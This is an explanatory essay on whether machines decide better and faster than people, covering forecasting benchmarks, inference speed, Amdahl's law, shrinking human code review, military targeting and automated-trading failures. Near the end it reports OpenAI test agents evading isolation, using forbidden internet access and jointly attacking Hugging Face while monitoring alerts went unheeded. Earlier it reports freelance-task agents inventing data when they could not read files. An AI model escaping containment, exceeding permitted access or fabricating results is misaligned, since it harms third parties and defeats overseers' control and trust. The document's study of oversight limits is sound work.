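Forecasting contests give the best current evidence about how well machines weigh uncertain information. As with unsolved mathematics problems, a model can't have stored the answers, and forecasters also have to decide which evidence to trust. The contests test prediction in Agrawal's sense, since forecasters don't have to decide which outcomes matter.

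The Brier score is a common measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses an adjusted version of this score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters were ahead of every model in October 2025. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters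 on ForecastBench*.

The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had also moved ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, often one-off events such as an election. The other half of the test covers series of numbers, such as share prices, where machines benefit from being able to look up a lot of data.

Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the two sides are equal, and this comparison is indirect. The superforecasters last gave forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises this objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another objection from one of the company's forecasters, that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will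 eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but both objections are sound, and the institute itself lists the old human forecasts as a caveat.

Metaculus avoids the problem by giving its professional forecasters and the bots the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals were more accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

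| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the gaps in 2026 is statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

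In September 2026, AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and that the questions looked only four months ahead.

The article also describes how companies try to give their bots better information. Mantic supplies paywalled data, and Preseen scores news pundits on past accuracy to decide which ones its system should use. But the winner was a bot that one man in Texas built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them, so their extra data may not be worth much.

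The bots depend heavily on external memory, because the latest news about a question is usually more recent than their training. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that thorough research makes up for models' weakness in judgement. He thinks models lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from experience, but that people often rely on it only because proper analysis would take too long. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could have done.

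### Calibration and the forecasts that decisions need

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who says 50 per cent before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about how any toss will land.

Poor calibration leads to bad decisions. Suppose that a type of payment has a 15 per cent chance of fraud but the bank's model puts it at 5 per cent. With the original costs of 1 for refusing a genuine payment and 9 for approving a fraudulent one, the bank approves these payments at an average cost of 1.35 each, when refusing them would have cost 0.85. The bank could correct for the model's error, but it would first have to measure that error by checking a long record of the model's estimates against what happened.

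Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence in its answers to exam questions matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but much less closely after the later stages that made it a more helpful chatbot. Today's forecasting bots must be reasonably well calibrated to score so well, since the Brier score heavily penalizes overconfidence. But Telling the Future reports that they are still sometimes too sure of their reasoning. A good tournament record also doesn't guarantee good calibration on medical or legal questions.

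Most forecasting tournament questions are about what will happen, but a decision maker needs to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog in late 2026 thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, though a better test was months away.

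Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, a forecaster can rightly predict that people who get it are more likely to die, even though the drug saves lives. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know what effect the drug has. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can go back to a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs, which they can't do with a patient's illness.

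AI forecasts of events years ahead are almost untested because the systems are too new. Forecasters also have known blind spots. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved one.

In fantasy football, people pick a team of real footballers and score points based on how those footballers perform, so they must both forecast and choose. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) found that seven teams run by chatbots averaged 499 points over eight rounds, close to the human average of 502 but about 75 points behind the top 1,000 players. The chatbots were weaker at choosing a captain, whose points count double. Seven teams over eight rounds is a small sample, and some of the gap may come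 from missing information, because whether a footballer will play at all is often the hardest thing to know.

### Research tasks

Research involves a longer chain of choices about which experiment to run, what to make of a strange result and when to give up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

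Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but they still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure combines two different kinds of help. A researcher might step in because the agent has misread a result, a mistake that better models could avoid. Or the researcher might say which of two good experiments they care about more, which even a perfect forecaster would need to be told.

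High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that the agents produced. That share alone is weak evidence of how much planning they did, because a plan can be a few lines long while the code to carry it out runs to thousands. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This describes how the company divides the work, and it may want people to make those choices even if its models could make them well.

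### How far the third premise holds

The third premise is largely true where someone has defined the question, decided how bad each outcome would be and can check the results. Models can combine information in new ways, and have done so in mathematical proofs that were checked. The best forecasting systems weigh evidence about as well as skilled people on questions about the next few months. But models' understanding is still uneven, even between similar questions.

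The premise remains unproven for many real decisions. How to treat the woman with the suspected clot depends on what each treatment would cause, and AI has its weakest record on forecasts of this kind. It also depends on how much risk of bleeding she would accept to avoid the danger from the clot. She could tell a model her preference, and it could take that into account sensibly, but it could not work out her preference from a larger store of facts.

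## How long a decision takes

The fourth premise is that machines make decisions of equal or better quality sooner than people do. The time a decision takes can have five parts: observing the situation, retrieving relevant knowledge, deliberating, acting, and waiting for something in the world to happen. The table gives invented but plausible times for the woman with the suspected blood clot.

| Part of the decision | Doctor | Model |
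|---|---|---|
| Observing: reading the notes | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Retrieving: finding the dose | 1 minute | Part of deliberating |
| Deliberating: weighing the clot against the bleeding | 4 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Acting: preparing and starting the drug | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Waiting: the scan | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 50 minutes 12 seconds |

The model reads, retrieves and deliberates 50 times as fast as the doctor, but the patient gets the drug only about 1.2 times as fast. If the doctor reads and thinks while the scan is under way, the model saves almost no time.

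### How fast people decide

Someone who only has to press a button when a light comes on takes about 0.2 seconds. There is nothing to weigh, so most of that time goes on getting the signal from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the finger. Choosing between several buttons takes longer. The psychologist William Edmund Hick measured how much longer in 1952, and Ray Hyman extended the work a year later. A common form of Hick's law is:

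reaction time = a + b × log₂ n

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for a simple reaction and b is the extra time for each bit of choice. With typical values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b, a person takes 0.35 seconds to choose between two buttons and 0.65 seconds to choose between eight. At 0.15 seconds per bit, the rate is about 7 bits a second, not far from Zheng and Meister's figure of 10.

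The law doesn't hold when the right response is obvious. In 1959, J. A. Leonard had people rest their fingers on keys and press whichever one vibrated, and the number of keys hardly affected how quickly they responded.

Hick's law also assumes that the signal is clear. When it isn't, people have to decide how long to keep looking. The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory decisions in 1978, describes this for choices between two options. Suppose a person watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most are going left or right. Each moment brings a little noisy evidence, which the brain adds to a running total. The total starts at zero and drifts unsteadily towards the right answer. When it reaches a boundary on either side, the person responds.

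If v is the average speed of the drift, A is the distance to each boundary and the amount of noise is fixed at 1, then:

share of errors = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2vA))

average deciding time = (A ÷ v) × tanh(vA)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as vA grows. Seeing the dots and moving the finger add a few tenths of a second to the decision time.

| Drift (v) | Distance to boundary (A) | Correct answers | Average deciding time |
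|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73 per cent | 0.23 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 88 per cent | 0.76 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 98 per cent | 1.93 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 98 per cent | 0.48 seconds |

The first three rows show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. People who are told to hurry behave as if their boundaries had moved closer together, so they answer sooner and make more mistakes. Each further gain in accuracy takes more time than the last.

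In the bottom row, the person does not have to trade accuracy for speed, because evidence builds up twice as fast and they are right in 98 per cent of cases while taking a quarter of the time. This is the best theoretical case for the fourth premise, since a machine that gets more out of each piece of evidence could be both faster and more accurate. But the drift also depends on how good the evidence is, and a blurred scan slows down every reader. Ratcliff's model was also made for choices that take a second or two, so it can only suggest how longer decisions work.

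### Why fast transistors don't make fast decisions

By Bostrom's figures, a microprocessor performs ten million steps in the time a nerve cell takes to send one signal. If that ratio held for decisions, a machine would need a ten-millionth of a second to recognize something that takes a person a second. But large language models take thousandths of a second to produce a single token, tens of thousands of times longer.

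The ratio compares a single step with a single signal and leaves out how many happen at once. The brain's nerve cells all work at the same time, so a second of thought can involve an enormous number of signals even though each cell is slow. AI chips also do many calculations at once, but a large network needs a huge number of them for each token.

The other problem is the distance between memory and calculation. A synapse both holds its strength and applies it to the signals that pass through. In most computers, the parameters sit in memory chips, and the processor has to fetch the ones it needs again for every token. Vultr, a company that rents out AI chips, explains in its documentation that generating tokens one at a time depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that the memory can deliver each second. That gives a simple lower limit:

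minimum time per token = active parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

Active parameters are the ones the network uses for a given token. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model that it released in November, of which 52 billion are active. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, that widely used chip reads 8 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second. At one byte per parameter, the limit is

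52 billion ÷ 8 trillion = 0.0065 seconds

or 6.5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The newer Rubin chip, which NVIDIA says is in full production, reads 19.2 terabytes a second.

| Hardware | Reading 52 billion parameters | Reading all 1.05 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 6.5 milliseconds | 131 milliseconds |
| One Rubin | 2.7 milliseconds | 55 milliseconds |
| Eight B200s sharing the work | 0.8 milliseconds | 16 milliseconds |

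The single-chip rows are only for comparison, since a B200 has 180 gigabytes of usable memory and the whole model needs at least six chips. Engineers split the model across several chips that read their shares at the same time, though passing results between chips adds a delay. They can also store each parameter in half a byte, which halves every figure in the table. On any of this hardware, using all the network's parameters for each token would take 20 times as long as using 52 billion.

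Storing more facts in the same parameters does not make a network slower, but adding parameters does, unless most of the network stays idle. More memory can therefore slow a machine's decisions, so it is wrong to argue that machines decide faster because they remember more.

The fastest memory is also small. Hashrate Index lists another NVIDIA chip, the Groq 3, with only about 500 megabytes of memory but a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes a second. It could read its whole memory in about 6 millionths of a second, whereas a Rubin chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes. Holding the whole Mistral model would take about 2,100 Groq chips, so a company can regain the lost speed by paying for many more chips.

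Working services are slower than the limit partly because many users share the hardware. Suppose 32 conversations each need one token, and the chip reads each parameter only once for all of them. Each token uses about 5 per cent of the parameters, so if each token's parameters were chosen independently, the 32 tokens would need about 80 per cent of the model. On one B200, reading that much takes about 105 milliseconds. Each user waits 16 times as long for a token as they would with the chip to themselves, but the chip produces about 300 tokens a second instead of 150.

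In a projection of how well its B200 servers would perform, NVIDIA counts one token every 50 milliseconds as "real time", after a wait of 5 seconds for the first token of an answer to a long text.

### What longer reasoning gains

Each reasoning token requires another pass through the network. A model that writes 2,000 of them before it answers needs at least 13 seconds at 6.5 milliseconds per token, or 100 seconds at 50 milliseconds.

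Models can answer more accurately when they spend longer reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on a difficult school mathematics exam, while o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74 per cent. OpenAI had also trained o1 differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to isolating it in 2025 by keeping the same model and adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning. Its score on the same exam rose from 50 to 57 per cent, a difference of two questions out of thirty.

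Exam questions stay the same while a student works on them, but many situations change before a person or machine can act. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes trading, robot control and video games as tasks of this kind, in which the reward depends on both the decision and the delay.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six kinds of video game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. The models received written descriptions of the game instead of images. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took an average of 19 seconds to respond. Jev took half a second because it is a decision model, which chooses among given options without writing text. In an example from *System1-Arena* (2026), Jev assesses a software flaw by giving each possible answer a probability, such as 1.00 for an attack over a network.

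GPT-6.1-sol played better in five of the six games when the game paused for each response. When the game kept running, it scored 1.51 on a scale where 100 means reaching a set target, and Jev scored 13.51. Even a short delay can be fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the description. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it went one square further down before turning and hit a decoy.

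Responding quickly was not enough to score well. One decision model answered in 0.41 seconds and scored 1.65, while the best model took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62.

Training may partly explain the poor result for reasoning. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on the video games Snake and Frogger. The game moved on each time the model had written a set number of tokens. A model that had learned in paused games lost at least 97 per cent of its reward when that number fell from 400 to 50. At 6.5 milliseconds per token, 50 tokens take about a third of a second, roughly as long as a person needs to choose between two buttons.

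A model trained under time pressure, with gradually shorter intervals, lost only 18 per cent on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on a new one. It also beat a version that never reasoned by an average of 33 per cent on the familiar tasks. Some reasoning therefore helped despite the delay, even under strong time pressure, provided that the model had learned how much it had time for. However, two simple games are a narrow test, and counting tokens leaves out network delays.

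Another solution is to do the slow thinking beforehand. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's lost games, try out corrections while the game was paused, and write instructions for later games. Jev then played without help, and its score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. People do much the same when they practise emergency drills, so they have less to work out in a real emergency.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

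On longer tasks, agents are usually faster than people. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 experienced freelancers to do 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo, with three people on each task. They gave the same tasks to four agents. When both the people and the agents succeeded, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time.

But the agents' work was worse overall, so the result supports only half of the fourth premise. When some agents could not read a file, they invented data and delivered plausible-looking results. The agents relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models would probably produce better work. Freelancers who used AI for steps within their normal workflow finished 24.3 per cent faster, but those who handed whole tasks to it were 17.7 per cent slower, largely because they had to check and correct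 the results.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's staff first find out how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to an agent's results to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is one half. It doesn't show how fast agents work, although news reports often quote it as if it did.

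An agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, using human time as the unit. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore take ten minutes or three hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on tasks they complete, but gives no exact figure because the time varies so much with the provider and the set-up. Agents are faster partly because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go, and their large memory saves time by leaving them less to look up.

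Trying again can sometimes fix a fast failure. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repeated attempts help.

An irreversible decision also needs a success rate far above 50 per cent. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. Nobody yet knows how long a task today's agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability.

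### The port of Bun

A recent example of fast work by agents is the translation of Bun, a program that developers use to run and test software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of code and got the new version through all of Bun's tests in 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

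Nobody has independently checked that guess, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence of it in his own copy.

Most of the speed came from running many agents at once. Up to 64 worked at a time, and together they wrote 690 million tokens. A single agent producing one token every 50 milliseconds would have needed 400 days, about as long as Sumner estimates for his three engineers. At first the agents undid one another's changes, so Sumner divided the agents between four separate copies of the code and forbade them to use certain commands.

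Writing the code took less time than getting it to work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that translating the code took about two days and fixing the compile errors took about 12 hours. Testing on every kind of computer that Bun supports ran from 8 to 14 May, more than half of the 11 days. In the first two days of testing, the number of files with failing tests fell from 972 to 23, but the agents took more than three further days to get everything to pass.

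Bun was an unusually suitable project because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and its existing tests, with more than a million checks, did not depend on the programming language. Even so, users found 19 faults that the old version did not have, and the team has since fixed them all. When Sumner published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after the agents had finished, the new version was still publicly available only as a preview.

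### Many decisions at once

Sixty-four agents can correct errors in 64 files at once, but they can't make any one agent produce its next token sooner. A hospital with a thousand sets of notes could give each to a separate copy of a model and finish them all in the time it takes to read one, but the other 999 copies wouldn't shorten the wait for the woman with the clot.

Copies of a model can improve a single decision by voting on it. When OpenAI had o1 solve each exam problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the model's score rose from 74 to 83 per cent. The attempts can run in parallel, so voting takes more computation but little extra time.

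Work that consists of successive steps gains much less. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra copies have to wait for that result just as one copy would. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made a similar point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors. His argument leads to a formula now known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the machine can speed up, and s is how many times faster it does that part of the work. In the hospital, reading, retrieving and deliberating take 10 of the 60 minutes, so p is one sixth. With s at 50, the formula gives the same overall speed-up as before, 1.2, and it cannot go above that however large s is.

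| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking that takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The numbers in the table are speed-ups for the whole decision. When half the time goes to things other than thinking, making the thinking 100 times as fast saves little more time than making it 10 times as fast.

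Waiting for permission or for other people can cancel the entire gain in speed. If a committee meets on the first Monday of each month, a proposal that took ten seconds to write and one that took three days both wait for the same meeting. Time people spend checking a machine's work also counts as waiting.

### Ten to a hundred times human speed

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicted AI that could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the range on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds.

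Those figures are reasonable for reading and writing. A very good typist would need about four minutes to copy a 500-word page, 12 times as long as the model takes to compose one. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need two minutes to read it, 60 times as long as the model. Models read faster than they write because they can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but have to produce new ones in order.

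The range does not apply to every decision. A person can choose a move in Snake in well under a second, but GPT-6.1-sol averaged 19 seconds per move in such games. Reasoning tokens also take time but add no text to the finished page, so a model that reasons at length before it writes will be slower than Amodei's figures imply.

Amodei doesn't claim that the world would speed up by 10 to 100 times. He lists what would hold back even a very intelligent machine: the slowness of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the limits of physics. Cells grow only so fast, and experiments on people can take decades.

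He also argues that intelligence can find ways around some of these delays, which is a good objection to a simple use of Amdahl's law. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in succession, each with one day of planning and three days of growing cells, for a total of 40 days. Planning 100 times as fast reduces this only to about 30 days. But a researcher who also chose better experiments might need just four, and finish in about 12 days. Most of that saving comes from better judgement, because each experiment avoided saves three days of waiting.

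Amodei expects that, over longer periods, machines will help replace slow animal experiments with faster methods and make clinical trials more efficient. This is plausible for laboratory methods, which researchers have often improved, but less certain for trials, which are slow partly because researchers must wait years to see whether patients are still well.

### Whether machines decide sooner

The fourth premise is true of a large and growing group of tasks in which the information is already on a computer, most of the time goes into reading, writing and calculating, and a test can show whether the result is right. The Bun port is the clearest example. Agents may do such tasks several times as fast as people, and much faster still when many agents can share the work.

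Large reasoning models currently can't react faster than people in situations that change within a second or two. Some simpler machines can. The controller of a car's airbag decides within a few hundredths of a second whether to inflate it, but the controller stores almost nothing and follows a simple rule that engineers worked out in advance.

For decisions such as the one about the woman's clot, a large memory makes little difference to speed as long as the scan takes 40 minutes, and its benefit to quality is mostly unproven. A large memory speeds up a decision mainly by saving the machine a search, and only if the machine doesn't have to read most of that memory.

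## Decisions faster than people can check

The fifth premise is that people lose control of the outcome when decisions outrun human checking, as they do with the agent that runs the hospital's drug pump. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Machines make decisions faster than people can review them.
2. Competition penalizes anyone who waits for the review.
3. Review therefore shrinks to a sample of the decisions, or to approval by habit.
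4. An error or a hostile act then does its damage, and perhaps spreads, before anyone intervenes.

Memory has only an indirect role here. If it makes machines more capable, people may hand them more decisions.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each making 1,000 decisions an hour about customers' refunds. If a person needs 30 seconds to check one decision, checking an hour's work takes

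100 × 1,000 × 30 seconds = 3,000,000 seconds

or about 830 hours. The company would need about 830 reviewers working without a break, more than eight for every agent.

Checking a random 1 per cent takes only about 8 reviewers. Suppose 100 of the hour's decisions are bad, each independently of the others, and the reviewers recognize every bad decision they see. Each bad decision has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

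1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

or 63 per cent. On average, the reviewers catch one bad decision and miss 99. If they recognize only half the bad decisions they look at, the chance of catching any falls to 39 per cent.

Sampling works much better against a fault that repeats than against a single bad decision. An agent that gets everything wrong makes a bad decision every 3.6 seconds, and a 1 per cent sample will include one after about six minutes on average. But a single disastrous decision has only a 1 per cent chance of being sampled. Sampling may therefore be enough for refunds, where six minutes of mistakes cost little, but not for an agent that can do serious harm with one action.

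### Code that arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Software companies already have this problem. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before accepting. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

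After ten months, the company had nearly doubled its output per developer. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
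| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39 per cent | About 21 per cent |
| A review by an AI program | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |

The totals changed even more than the percentages. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it was handling 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers also commented on more requests, about 65 compared with 39 before, but most of their extra reviews were approvals without comment. The third step predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that reviewers were approving by habit, because a good change may need no comment.

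He and colleagues found no sign of the fourth step. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, and the paper warns that they miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, but they would probably have shown a sudden collapse in quality.

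There is also some evidence of the pressure in the second step. He et al. mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between those who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want a person to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review code. The paper warns that the growing load can cause fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

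### Military decisions

Delay can do far more harm in war than in business. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds. For decades, navies have therefore had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches them to that mode. The crew decides beforehand when to allow this but does not approve each shot.

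Planning an attack allows more time, but AI now produces plans faster than officers can read them. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described an exercise in which software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all the software's plans were workable. An officer who spent two minutes checking each of the ten would need 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three.

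Armies are also choosing targets faster. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. With software, about 20 people could match the output of a unit that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

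One account of approval by habit comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024 about an AI system called Lavender. They said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked as a target early in the war in Gaza, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, including about 18 mistakes. The Israeli army disputed the account and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

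These figures come from an exercise, a goal and a disputed report, and armed forces publish little about how long officers actually spend on each decision. Still, the figures show that human approval can remain a formal requirement even when officers have too little time for it to be of much use.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the official report. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the rate of selling at 9 per cent of all trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. An earlier sale of that many contracts had taken the firm more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

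High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth, so trading was heavy even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In 14 seconds, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, which treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers, that trading alone added about 2,400 contracts to the amount the program would sell.

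No person could follow the fall as it happened. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, said in a 2011 speech that the last 6 points of one drop took 5 milliseconds, while a blink takes 300 to 400. At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and then began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Other firms' trading programs had built-in pauses too, and when many paused at once, few buyers remained. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of the shares. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below earlier levels, some at a cent and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled the trades made at those extreme prices.

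Much of the damage came from the programs' speed and the way they reacted to one another. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by getting their trades in ahead of everyone else. The economist Charles Jones points out in *What do we know about high-frequency trading* that similar crashes have happened in markets where people traded by hand. But fast machines can make a crash happen within a few minutes.

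### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still had old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 45 minutes on 1 August. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

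Knight's staff could have noticed the problem much earlier. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the faulty code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

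The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The firm accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have cut off the orders within a second.

The failure at Knight began with a human error and became a disaster because the system sent orders so quickly and had no automatic stop. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have sent 270 orders in 45 minutes instead of millions. More human reviewers would hardly have helped, since Knight's managers could already see that something was wrong.

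### The attack on Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within hours of the first post on their main message board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

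The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Monitoring software detects unusual activity. Staff link it to a test but advise that stopping the test is not required. |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised system offline. |
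| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 8 July | Agents in these tests get access to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring software raises a new alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and stops the tests. |

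This incident was much slower than the two financial ones. An OpenAI team saw early signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in, and monitoring software raised an alert two weeks before it. OpenAI's main response came nine days after the break-in began. By then, the attack had died down because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July. People had time to act but didn't recognize how serious the problem was.

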